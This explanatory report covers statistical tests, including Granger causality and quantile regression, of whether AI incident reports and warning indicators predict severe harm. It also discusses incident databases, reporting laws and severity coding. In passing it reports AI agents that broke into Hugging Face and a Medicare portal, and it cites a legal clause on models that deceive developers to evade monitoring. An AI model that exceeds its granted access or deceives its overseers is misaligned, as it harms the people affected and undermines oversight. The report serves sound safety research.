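# Testing whether AI incident reports and warning indicators predict severe outcomes

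## What it means for an indicator to predict severe outcomes

Companies that deploy AI systems, regulators, and independent researchers keep records of what goes wrong with those systems. The records include reports of harm, near misses, alerts from software that monitors systems in use, and the results of safety tests. People collect them to find the cause of a failure, comply with a law, or settle who was responsible. They also hope that small, frequent problems will give warning of rare, severe ones. Statisticians have methods for testing this kind of prediction. Many come from finance, where banks and their supervisors want warning of the worst trading days and care much less about ordinary ones.

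Few people have tested whether AI incident reports and warning indicators predict severe outcomes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of how humans might lose control of AI systems, lists as an open research question which indicators could mark a minor deviation as a warning shot for more severe events. Answering it requires precise terms, partly because "predict" has several meanings, and an indicator can predict severe outcomes in one sense but not another.

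### Indicators, outcomes and exposure

An *indicator* is a quantity known before the outcome and proposed as a warning, such as the weekly rate of monitor alerts or a count of minor incidents. The *outcome* is the harm or loss to be predicted, measured per period, per system or per unit of use. The *forecast horizon* is the time from when the indicator becomes known to the period in which the outcome occurs. With a horizon of one week, this week's alerts must help predict next week's harm.

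How an analyst measures the outcome limits what she can test. Financial loss and the number of people affected are quantities, but reputational damage is hard to quantify, as the OECD's *Name it to tame it* points out. If she records losses in dollars, she can run every test that follows from the ideas below, but if she records only whether anything serious happened each month, she can test only whether the indicator predicts that such events occur.

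An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD, makes the same distinction, classifying near misses as "AI hazards". It reserves "serious AI incident" for deaths, serious injuries, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and similarly severe harms. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions in use and found that the EU's AI Act, like the OECD, covers harm that has happened, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public repository, also includes "near harm". California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, includes one kind of event that need not have hurt anyone: a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially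 raises catastrophic risk.

The definition of an incident can ruin a test of whether near misses predict incidents. If the database counts near misses as incidents, near misses this month will predict "incidents" next month simply because near misses tend to persist, even if nobody ever gets hurt. A related problem arises because, as Perset and Aranda remark, smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one. The small incidents are then part of the outcome, and they count as a warning only if they came before the period in which the analyst measures that outcome.

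*Exposure* is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as miles driven or queries answered. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, call it "the opportunity for harm to occur" and warn that a raw count of incidents mixes three things: how readily people report, how much they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use does harm. Suppose a chatbot service's users, alerts and injuries all double in a quarter. The alert count seems to predict the injuries very well, but the number of users would have predicted them just as well, and each conversation is as dangerous as before. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, similarly note that a fleet of driverless cars has more chances to crash when it covers more miles. They also distinguish monitoring signals from validated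 measurements of what a system can do. A company may log every alert accurately without knowing whether alerts measure safety.

The remaining terms describe the outcome's distribution. A *quantile* is the value that the outcome stays below with a stated probability, so a weekly loss exceeds its 0.99 quantile in one week out of a hundred. Banks call this figure Value at Risk. The *tail* is the rare, most severe end of the distribution, and an *exceedance* is an outcome above a fixed threshold. One can describe the tail by choosing a probability and finding the corresponding quantile, or by choosing a threshold and finding the probability of an exceedance. *Volatility*, usually measured by the variance, is the spread of outcomes around their mean when that spread changes over time.

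### Two forecasts, with and without the indicator

An indicator that rises before harm does may still fail to predict severe outcomes. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) contains a simulation in which two structural indicators of a fleet of AI agents run one month ahead of the incident rate. Their correlations with the next month's rate were about 0.6 for a medium-sized organisation, about 0.42 for a small one and roughly −0.47 for a large one. Incident rates may well resemble the previous month's rates, so even a correlation of 0.6 does not show whether an indicator adds any predictive information to the current month's rate. The simulation also measures how often incidents occur, not how severe they are.

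Economists have a stricter standard. Granger (1969), in *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods*, proposed making the best available forecast of a series twice, once with a second series among the inputs and once without it. If leaving it out makes the forecast worse, the second series "causes" the first. The idea now goes by the name of *Granger causality*. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, a tutorial on the subject, set it out as a contest between two regressions. With a single lag these are

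Yₜ₊₁ = a + bYₜ + error

Yₜ₊₁ = a + bYₜ + cXₜ + error

where Y is the outcome, X the indicator and t the week, and the analyst estimates a and b afresh in each. X Granger-causes Y if the second equation fits significantly better, which comes down to whether c differs from zero. The first equation is the bar to clear. It already contains last week's harm, so an indicator that merely repeats last week's harm gains nothing.

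Granger's original definition used all the information in the universe. He conceded that this was unrealistic and replaced it with a chosen set of series. If a series outside that set drives both X and Y, the test may report what he called "spurious causality". In the chatbot service example above, the missing series is exposure. The remedy is to include exposure in both forecasts or to work with rates.

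A long recording interval can also hide how far an indicator leads harm. If alerts precede harm by three days but the company records both by month, most alerts fall in the same month as the harm they preceded, and the order is lost. Granger gave quarterly economic data as a hypothetical example, and suggested that in many economic situations an apparently simultaneous effect would disappear with more frequent recording.

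In *Granger Causality in Extremes*, Bodik and Pasche (2024) stress that Granger causality is predictive and does not describe what would happen under an intervention, unless one can assume that there is no hidden common cause. This is because, as Butler and colleagues explain, different mechanisms can produce identical probability distributions, so predictive success alone cannot distinguish between them. This limitation may not matter when an indicator is used only as a warning, but it matters a great deal when choosing a remedy. For example, muting a monitor would lower the alert count without making anyone safer.

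There is one more choice hidden in the definition. A "worse" forecast is worse by some yardstick, and the 1969 paper used the variance of the forecast error. Its author remarked that another yardstick might lead to another conclusion, and suggested "causality in mean" as a better name for what he was testing. Chuang, Kuan and Lin (2009), in *Causality in Quantiles and Dynamic Stock Return-Volume Relations*, state the general version. X fails to Granger-cause Y only if

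F(y | past of Y and X) = F(y | past of Y) for every y,

where F is the probability that the next outcome is at most y. The whole distribution has to stay put when X joins the inputs. If it does, the mean stays put as well, but the reverse does not hold, and severe outcomes live in the gap.

### Two constructed cases

Suppose the indicator X is either 0 or 1, and past losses add no information about next week's loss once X is known. When X = 0, next week's loss follows a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, in arbitrary units.

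In Case A, X = 1 doubles the standard deviation and leaves the mean unchanged. X = 1 could mark, for example, the week after a model update, when the system's behaviour is more erratic in both directions.

In Case B, X = 1 adds a 0.5% chance that the loss is 20. Nothing changes in the other 99.5% of flagged weeks. An example might be an agent that holds a password it almost never misuses.

| Next week's loss | X = 0 | Case A, X = 1 | Case B, X = 1 |
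|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 | 10.05 |
| Variance | 1 | 4 | about 1.5 |
| 0.99 quantile | 12.33 | 14.65 | about 12.57 |
| 0.999 quantile | 13.09 | 16.18 | 20 |
| Chance of a loss above 13 | 0.00135 | 0.067 | 0.0063 |
| Chance of a loss above 18 | almost nothing | 0.00003 | 0.005 |

In Case A the best forecast of the average loss is 10 whatever X is. The two regressions therefore forecast it equally well, and more data will not change that. Yet a loss above 13 has become about fifty times as likely. The mean stays at 10 because the good weeks improve as much as the bad weeks worsen. The 0.01 quantile falls from 7.67 to 5.35, and the 0.99 quantile rises by the same amount.

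Something close to Case A occurs in real markets. Chuang and colleagues studied daily returns and trading volume on three stock indices in New York and London from 1990 to mid-2006. On the days after high volume, the low quantiles of returns were lower and the high quantiles were higher, and both effects were stronger towards the extremes. The two effects cancelled in an ordinary regression, so the conventional test may find that volume does not predict the mean return.

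Changes in the mean and the spread can also offset each other in only one tail. Tobias Adrian, Nina Boyarchenko and Domenico Giannone, in Liberty Street Economics' *Vulnerable Growth* (2018), related US economic growth over the coming year to an index of financial conditions. When credit tightened, the bottom quantiles of growth dropped and the top ones hardly moved. They traced this to a lower mean combined with higher volatility, which both lower the bottom quantiles but offset each other at the top. Other economists have since disputed how much warning of this kind financial data give. The same arithmetic applies to harm with the signs reversed, so if higher values of an indicator go with both a higher average loss and a wider spread, the relationship will be clearest in the upper tail.

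Case B is harder. The mean does move, so in principle X passes the original test, but it moves by only 0.05. If half of all weeks are flagged, knowing X cuts the average squared error of the forecast by about one part in two thousand. The variance rises by half, but the increase comes from one flagged week in two hundred. In a year of 52 flagged weeks, there is a 77% chance that no loss of 20 occurs, in which case the flagged weeks look the same as the others and no statistical method can tell them apart. Liu, Liu and colleagues, writing about financial risk, object to volatility for this reason: it represents small risks adequately but fails where extreme movements occur only occasionally. They add that it treats gains and losses alike.

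### Three kinds of test

A quantile test checks whether the indicator shifts a chosen high quantile of the outcome. In Case A, the 0.99 quantile shifts by 2.3, more than two of the original standard deviations. In Case B, it shifts by only about 0.24, but the 0.999 quantile is 20. The result therefore depends on which quantile the analyst chooses and whether she has enough weeks of data to estimate it.

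A test on volatility checks whether the spread of outcomes changes with the indicator. It suits Case A, where the variance quadruples but the mean stays the same. Bodik and Pasche note that standard finance models of changing volatility also allow the variance to be predicted without the mean. A wider spread alone is not a warning of harm, because it may come from unusually good weeks.

Tests on extreme events check only whether the indicator changes the chance that a loss exceeds a threshold, or the size of the loss when it does. Hong, Liu and Wang (2009) introduced a version for financial markets in *Granger causality in risk and detection of extreme risk spillover*, where risk means the tail of the distribution. *Tail Granger causalities and where to find them* (2020) defines a closely related version, in which past extremes of one series improve the forecast of extremes in another. An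 AI indicator need not be extreme, since a modest rise in alerts could precede a disaster. With a fixed threshold, the result depends heavily on where the analyst sets it. For example, Case A is about ten times as dangerous as Case B at a threshold of 13, but Case B is more than a hundred times as dangerous as Case A at 18.

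## Turning incident reports into usable data

The tests above need one dated series for the indicator and another for the outcome. Incident records rarely come in that form. The people who keep them want to inform the public, enforce a law or find out what went wrong, and they count different events under different rules.

### The main records in late 2026

Two of the main public collections draw on the news. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from the public and from experts, and its editors file all reports of one event under a single incident number. They do not check every factual claim themselves, so an entry may rest on an allegation. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, counted 1,597 incidents in the database on 27 July 2026. The OECD's monitor uses software to group news articles about the same event, without needing submissions. It relies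 on a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In November 2026 the OECD listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its reports from AIID and uses a language model to classify each incident by type of risk and rate the harm.

California has much stricter reporting rules for one technology, autonomous vehicles. Companies that test them on the state's public roads must report collisions within ten days and autonomous mileage once a year, or face penalties. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat these reports as the closest available approximation to a true count.

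Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models only recently became subject to reporting duties. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act allows 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 otherwise. It covers high-risk systems, however, and the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for those systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

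| Record | Who reports | What triggers an entry | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | The public and experts, mostly from news | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Yes |
| OECD monitor | News outlets, through software | News of an AI incident or hazard | Yes, as hazards |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Nobody separately | An entry in the AI Incident Database | Yes |
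| California collision reports | Companies testing autonomous vehicles | A collision | No |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; certain deception of the developer | Only the deception clause |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | No |

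Information on severity is less complete. AIID hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of them to the whole database. MIT's ratings are meant to fill that gap. The laws build severity into their reporting thresholds, so they produce no record of events that fall below them.

Those thresholds mostly require confirmed harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) counts under SB 53 only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may see its model help someone with a weapon and never learn what that person did next. The law's bar for catastrophe is also high, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a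 platform for sharing AI models, Californian officials said the breach fell below the reporting threshold, according to GovAI's brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The brief recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

Gomez and colleagues also ran ten incidents through their own escalation procedure. It worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but diffuse harm was harder to handle. By OpenAI's figures, about 500,000 people a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts while using ChatGPT, but no single conversation would cross a threshold. The procedure caught this case only because it grouped incidents with a common root cause, which neither SB 53 nor the EU's Act does in practice. For such harms, Gomez and colleagues would trigger escalation when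 the rate changes abnormally.

Incident reports filed only after harm occurs are a poor basis for a statistical test. They leave out near misses, which could serve as an indicator. They also leave out warnings that were not followed by harm, so an analyst cannot count false alarms. Even if every report on a disaster mentions an earlier control failure, such failures may also be common in systems that never hurt anyone.

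### From a count to a rate

The three influences on a raw count that Mengesha and colleagues distinguish multiply together, roughly as follows:

recorded incidents ≈ harm rate × exposure × share of harmful events reported so far

Suppose a chatbot service has the following two quarters. All the figures are invented.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents recorded so far | 20 | 40 |
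| Share of eventual reports already in | 100% | 80% |
| Incidents after delay correction | 20 | 50 |
| Conversations | 10 million | 40 million |
| Reported incidents per million conversations | 2 | 1.25 |
| Share of harmful events that anyone ever reports | 20% | 25% |
| Harmful events per million conversations | 10 | 5 |

The count has doubled, and yet each conversation is half as dangerous as before.

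The first step is to correct for reporting delay. The analyst measures how long older incidents took to reach the record and estimates what fraction of reports arrives within a given time. If 80% of reports have arrived by now, the corrected count for 40 recorded incidents is 40 / 0.8 = 50. Epidemiologists call this *nowcasting*. Abraham and colleagues found that incidents with autonomous vehicles took 170 days on average to reach the AI Incident Database (AIID), although the curve they fitted implies a median of about 17 days. The average is higher because a minority of reports arrive very late. For deepfakes since 2021, the median delay is one day.

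The correction is least reliable for the most recent months, which matter most for warning. Abraham and colleagues allowed it to multiply the latest month's deepfake count by up to five, which multiplies any chance variation in a handful of reports by the same factor. The correction also assumes that severe and minor incidents reach the record equally fast. If newspapers cover deaths at once and lesser failures months later, it will add severe incidents that never happened. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption, but the checks they report test the shape of the delay curve, not whether the assumption holds.

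Incident rates are easy to calculate once someone has measured exposure, but hardly anyone has done so outside driverless cars. Santoro (2026) notes in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that no registry covers the use of generative AI and that employers need not disclose when AI screens job candidates. In hospitals, the difficulty is choosing which measure of exposure to use. Analysts could divide injuries by the number of outputs a model produces, the number of decisions in which a clinician responds to its advice, or the number of patient encounters in which it is running. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same injuries give very different rates depending on the measure.

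The propensity to report is the hardest of the three to estimate because nobody observes the harm that goes unreported. If the reporting share in the table had fallen to 10% in the second quarter instead of rising to 25%, the same 50 incidents would imply 12.5 harmful events per million conversations, and the service would have become more dangerous. According to an essay from the AI Incident Database, legal liability gives companies a reason to keep quiet, since nobody can sue for damages without first establishing a harm.

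Analysts use media attention as a stand-in. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues fitted the equation

log(expected incidents) = a + b·time + c·time² + d·attention + log(exposure)

where attention is the volume of Google searches for "deepfake". They treated whatever the equation left unexplained as excess risk. A rise of one standard deviation in searches went with 88% more incidents, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect (p = 0.121). For a study of severe outcomes this adjustment has an awkward side effect. A shocking incident makes people search, so removing the influence of attention may remove part of the harm as well.

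The OECD instead divides the number of incidents by the number of AI-related events in the news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation by its analysts, reported that incidents had risen in number but stayed stable as a share of those events. This measure adjusts for how much journalists write about AI, which may have little to do with how much people use it. For example, coverage of a wave of product launches would lower the share even if AI had become no safer.

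Reporting can also create a false warning. Suppose a scandal makes people report more of everything, and near misses reach the record in days while serious incidents take months. The count of near misses will rise before the count of serious incidents, even if neither has become more common.

### Checking one record against another

Abraham and colleagues tested how well press-based data match the facts by comparing 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from AIID with California's collision reports. The AIID incidents span July 2014 to February 2025 and are covered by 565 reports, while the California data start in January 2019. The researchers count 85 shared months, but the dates they give overlap for only 74.

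The two series are only weakly correlated, at 0.123. AIID never has more than four incidents in a month, whereas California has up to 22 collisions. Shifting one series by up to six months in either direction, to allow for delays in news coverage, raised the correlation to at most 0.199, with AIID two months behind. No shift produced a statistically significant correlation. With so few months of data, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.21 to be significant, so a weak link remains possible.

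They then sorted each month into one of six phases modelled on epidemics, which run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". A month's phase depended on how many incidents it had and on the trend over three months. The two records agreed on the phase in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would produce 9.7%. *Cohen's kappa* expresses agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that was possible:

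κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

Incident counts based on news coverage can rise even when collisions fall. In October 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company, suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in California's reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In AIID the average rose slightly over the following six months, which the paper attributes to press coverage of the suspension.

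Some of the disagreement comes from scope. The 75 incidents include Tesla cars under human supervision, a few events outside California and a case involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. AIID might have done better in a comparison restricted to the same fleets. The exposure data are also mismatched, because they cover only miles driven in California. Dividing the incidents by those miles gave a rate of 1.67 per million miles between December 2020 and November 2024. The rate drifted down over that period while the raw count stayed flat. Abraham and colleagues take this to mean that growth in driving explains the number of incidents. They may be right, but a drift of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274).

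They conclude that statistics on incident counts cannot identify the phase, but that experts who read the reports and know the industry can. From AIID's reports they identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's deployment by June 2022 and its exit in October 2023. However, they used no independent panel and already had access to California's data. A more serious problem is that they assume companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that harm follows mileage. An expert who starts from that assumption can spot a new fleet but will miss a decline in safety. They concede that they found changes in deployment, not in underlying risk.

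For deepfakes there is no second record to compare. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They used the stars that users had given eight deepfake programs on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as a proxy for exposure, and halved each star's weight every two years. The incident series adjusted for exposure jumps in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surges, and its average over the remaining 43 months is 0.43 standard deviations above the baseline. The jump still appears when the half-life and several other settings are changed.

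That kind of robustness does not show that stars measure use. Between February and September 2025, AIID gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period. But in a finer breakdown of the series, the star-adjusted figure fell almost to its historical mean because the number of stars had multiplied. The paper leaves open whether risk fell or stars grew faster than incidents. It also uses the case to make a separate argument for expert judgement. Regulators can halt a few robotaxi fleets, but nobody can recall software that anonymous users have copied thousands of times, and incident counts don't show this difference.

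Neither case tests whether anything predicts severe harm. The comparison with California checks whether two records rise and fall together, and it counts a dented bumper the same as a death. Whether or not the records match, the comparison can't show whether minor incidents precede major ones or whether a record contains warnings of the worst crashes.

### Coding severity

Testing whether incident reports predict severe outcomes requires a reliable measure of severity. The rating available in the autonomous-vehicle data classed 33 incidents as negligible, 39 as minor, three as substantial and none as severe. Abraham and colleagues note that known fatal crashes, including those of a Tesla in May 2016 and an Uber test car in March 2018, did not receive the top rating. The rating measured impact on national security, not physical injury, so an analyst who relied on it would have had no severe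 outcomes to predict. Abraham and colleagues recommend a validated scale such as KABCO, which American road-safety agencies use and which runs from property damage to death.

Expert readers do not agree very well either. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm each. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.31, which statisticians conventionally call "fair". The reviewers then settled their differences, and when the researchers compared eight language models with the resulting consensus, several scored above 0.31.

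This is encouraging because models could make it cheaper to code thousands of reports, but 0.31 is a low standard. The comparison also somewhat favours the models, because they were compared with a consensus, which is probably less noisy than the individual judgements the reviewers were compared with. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same rating 94% of the time when the researchers ran it again, but it could be repeating the same mistakes. The test also used only ten incidents, chosen to cover the main types of risk, which is too few to show much about how reliably a model recognises the rare severe case.

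When severe incidents are rare, even small coding errors can distort the data. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 incidents are truly severe, and that a coder recognises 80% of those but also marks 2% of the rest as severe. The coder's list will contain about 28 incidents, of which only 8 are truly severe. An indicator that perfectly predicted the truly severe incidents would look mediocre when tested against this list.

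Some harms also fit the scales badly. Gomez and colleagues found that psychological harm from chatbots and a large volume of non-consensual deepfakes each scored level 3 out of 5 in several categories. Their procedure escalates incidents only at level 4 and has no way to add scores across categories.

Measuring severity by dollar losses would avoid rating scales, and American companies already report material losses to investors. To check how often AI incidents appear in those reports, Chincholikar and Chawla matched 307 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026 to 21 listed companies and searched the companies' securities filings for the 12 months after each incident. The companies specifically disclosed only four incidents (1.3%). Three more appeared through a related lawsuit or investigation. For another 278, the filings contained general language about the same kind of technology or harm, and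 for the remaining 22 they contained nothing relevant. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues similarly found in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) that companies had themselves reported fewer than 2% of 1,901 incidents.

The incidents that companies disclosed in filings tended to have a visible financial or legal cost, such as about $304 million at Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, then part of General Motors. A test on extreme losses needs only the largest ones, but seven cases are far too few, and an incident missing from the filings may still have caused a large loss. Chincholikar and Chawla found no statistically significant link between disclosure and severity. Companies had disclosed two of 42 severe incidents, one of 50 moderate ones and four of 215 limited ones, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.61). They calculate that, with so few disclosures, they had only a 23% probability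 of detecting even a threefold difference between severe and limited incidents.

### What was known at the time

A forecast can use only information that the forecaster had when making it. Incident databases make this rule easy to break because they often file an event under the date it happened rather than the date anyone found out about it.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct the timeline of a breach of an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into the portal on 19 June 2026. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of runs. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, and staff there noticed the email a day later. The public learned of the breach on 24 September, 97 days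 after it happened. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) describes it as the latest of several cases that OpenAI disclosed well after they occurred.

An analyst might use a database compiled in December to test whether rogue-agent incidents in June predicted worse ones in July. The database would place the Medicare breach in June, so the indicator would include information that no forecaster had at the time. On the documented dates, OpenAI could have used the breach in a forecast from about 12 August, the Australian agency from 11 September and everyone else from 24 September. The date on which the breach should enter the indicator therefore depends on whose warning system the analyst wants to test.

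The dataset should record two dates for every incident, the date it happened and the date the forecaster could first have known of it. The indicator for a given week then includes only incidents already known by that week. The analyst should assign each outcome to the date of the harm and wait for late reports before measuring it.

Existing records often lack one of the two dates. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched, 1,036 had a date on which the harm began. The other 865 had only the date under which a database listed them. Their results held under either date, but for nearly half of these incidents an analyst could not establish whether a warning came before or after the harm. The choice of date can also reverse a trend. Counting by report date had shown a decline in autonomous-vehicle incidents, but Abraham and colleagues found an increase when they used the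 date of the event.

Corrections can also introduce information that was not available at the time of the forecast. California's companies report their mileage once a year, so a monthly crash rate was not available in the month it describes. Delay curves must be based on delays that analysts had already observed by the forecast date. Severity labels change as well. MIT plans to reclassify the whole of AIID with a newer model, and a test that uses the new labels for 2023 would give its forecaster a judgement made years later. The deepfake series has the same problem. Abraham and colleagues used data that run to September 2025 to locate its break in March 2022, so the fact that the break came a year before the surge in raw counts does not show that the method would have given early warning. To test that, someone would have to rerun the method month by month on the reports available in 2022.

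## Tests on the quantiles of the outcome

An analyst who has dated series for the indicator and the outcome can test whether the indicator shifts a high quantile of the outcome. Most of these tests build on *quantile regression*, which fits a chosen quantile much as ordinary regression fits a mean.

### Quantile regression

Ordinary regression chooses the line that minimises the average squared error. An error of 3 costs the same in either direction, and the best single forecast is the mean. Quantile regression uses a lopsided penalty instead, which statisticians call the *check loss*. If u is the outcome minus the forecast, the penalty at quantile τ is

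τ × u when the outcome is above the forecast,

(1 − τ) × |u| when it is below.

At the 0.99 quantile, the penalty is 0.99 for each unit of underestimate and 0.01 for each unit of overestimate, so the best forecast is high. If the analyst raises her forecast slightly, the total penalty grows at a rate of 0.01 for every week whose loss is below the forecast and shrinks at a rate of 0.99 for every week whose loss is above it. The two effects balance at the 0.99 quantile, where 99 weeks have losses below the forecast for each week above it.

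To bring in the indicator, the analyst makes the forecast depend on it:

Qτ(Yₜ₊₁) = a + bXₜ + cYₜ

Here Qτ(Yₜ₊₁) is the τ quantile of next week's outcome, given this week's indicator X and outcome Y. She estimates a, b and c separately for each quantile. The slope b is how much the quantile changes when the indicator is one unit higher and this week's outcome is the same. (In the earlier regressions for the mean, b was the coefficient on the past outcome.) Suppose X counts alerts in hundreds and Y is in thousands of dollars. A slope of 40 at the 0.99 quantile means that 100 extra alerts go with a 0.99 quantile that is $40,000 higher, though most weeks may be no worse than before.

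The fitted line depends on which outcomes lie above it, but not on how far above. If the worst loss in the data had been ten times as large, the estimate would be the same. This is useful when outliers are errors or freak events, but it is a serious drawback when they are the harm the analyst wants to predict, because the 0.99 quantile marks where the worst 1% of weeks begin and doesn't measure how bad they get.

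### Testing the slope

The basic test is whether b is zero at a high quantile. The analyst divides her estimate of b by its standard error and, by convention, rejects zero if the ratio is above 1.96 or below -1.96. A rejection means that the indicator helps predict that quantile even after accounting for last week's harm.

It does not mean that the indicator says more about severe outcomes than about ordinary ones. Suppose every loss is 2 units higher in weeks after a public holiday, whether the week is good or bad. An indicator for those weeks has a slope of 2 at the 0.99 quantile, but also at the median and everywhere else. An ordinary regression would have found the same relationship, probably with less data. To claim that an indicator is especially informative about the tail, the analyst has to reject the hypothesis that the slopes are equal, for example with

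z = [b(0.99) − b(0.5)] / standard error of the difference.

Both estimates come from the same weeks, so the standard error of their difference must account for the correlation between them. Checking separately whether each estimate is significant does not test whether the slopes differ. Even when the true slopes are identical, the estimate can be significant at one quantile and insignificant at another because one estimate is more precise.

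Growth in exposure can also create unequal slopes. If a service doubles its users and every loss doubles, a median of 10 becomes 20 and a 0.99 quantile of 12.3 becomes 24.7. The slopes are then 10 and 12.3, which looks like a tail effect even though the service has only grown. Taking logarithms of the losses makes both slopes log 2, because the quantile of a logarithm is the logarithm of the quantile, which is not true of means. Dividing the losses by exposure also works if exposure has been measured.

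For the two constructed cases, one can work out the true slopes. Maynard, Shimotsu and Kuriyama (2024), in *Inference in Predictive Quantile Regressions*, give a formula for indicators that change both the centre and the spread of the outcome. If

Y = m₀ + m₁X + (s₀ + s₁X)e,

where e is noise unrelated to X, the slope at quantile τ is m₁ + s₁ × (the τ quantile of e). In Case A the indicator leaves the centre alone and adds 1 to the standard deviation, so m₁ = 0 and s₁ = 1. The slope is then just the quantile of a standard normal distribution. Case B needs a separate calculation, because its rare loss of 20 does not fit the formula.

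| Quantile | Slope in Case A | Slope in Case B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 6.91 |

Case A suits these tests well. The slope is zero at the median and rises steadily towards the highest quantiles, so both null hypotheses (a zero slope in the tail and equal slopes across quantiles) are false. The usual large-sample formula gives an 80% chance of detecting the slope at the 0.9 quantile with about 70 flagged and 70 unflagged weeks.

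In Case B, the same calculation at the 0.99 quantile gives about 7,800 weeks of each kind, or 300 years of records. An analyst who tested only that quantile would probably conclude that the indicator was useless, because the rare loss of 20 lies above the quantile.

Karpman, Lahiry and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Financial Networks Using Quantile Regression and Granger Causality*, used tail slopes to map which firms' returns predict other firms' bad months. They studied 75 large American financial firms and 30 Indian banks in rolling 36-month windows. For the American firms, links in the lower tail detected periods of financial stress more sensitively than links in the mean. For the Indian banks, mapping the two tails separately distinguished periods when good news connected the banks from periods when bad news did.

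These results concern stock returns, and the windows are short. Karpman and colleagues give 0.05 as an example of a low quantile, and only about two months in 36 fall below it. They also estimated a version with every firm's returns in the regression, to avoid what Granger called spurious causality. That version can have more coefficients than observations, so they used a penalty that shrinks weak coefficients to zero.

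### Causality in quantiles without a straight line

A linear model can miss a curved relationship. For example, losses might be high both after weeks with very many alerts and after weeks with almost none because the monitor had broken. The best-fitting straight line could then be flat.

Jeong, Härdle and Song (2012), in *A Consistent Nonparametric Test for Causality in Quantile*, proposed a test that does not assume a shape. Its null hypothesis is that

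Qτ(Yₜ₊₁ | past of Y and X) = Qτ(Yₜ₊₁ | past of Y).

This applies Granger's comparison of two forecasts to one quantile. The calculation, which Jeong and Härdle (2008) set out in an earlier version of the paper, has four steps.

1. Forecast the τ quantile for each week from past outcomes alone. The method looks for weeks with similar histories, gives the closest matches the most weight, and takes the quantile of what happened next.
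2. Give each week a score e. The score is 1 − τ if the outcome was at or below the forecast and −τ if it was above. At the 0.99 quantile an ordinary week scores 0.01, and a week that overshoots the forecast scores −0.99.
3. Multiply the scores of every pair of weeks, and weight each product by how similar the two weeks' histories were. The histories now include the indicator.
4. Average the weighted products and divide by the standard error of that average. If the indicator is irrelevant, the result follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. A large positive value rejects the null hypothesis.

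In symbols, the average in the last step is

J = [1 / (T(T − 1)hᵐ)] × Σ K((zₜ − zₛ)/h) eₜeₛ

where the sum runs over all pairs of different weeks t and s. T is the number of weeks, z a week's history, and m the number of variables in that history. K is the weight, which is largest for similar histories, and h determines how similar two weeks must be to count.

The product is 0.98 for two overshoots, −0.0099 for an overshoot and an ordinary week, and 0.0001 for two ordinary weeks. These products roughly cancel if overshoots are unrelated to the indicator. If overshoots cluster after high readings, similar weeks will include more pairs of overshoots than expected by chance, and J will be positive.

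A rejection shows that the chance of an overshoot depends on the indicator. It does not show in which direction, because J estimates a squared quantity:

(chance of staying at or below the forecast, given the full history − τ)²

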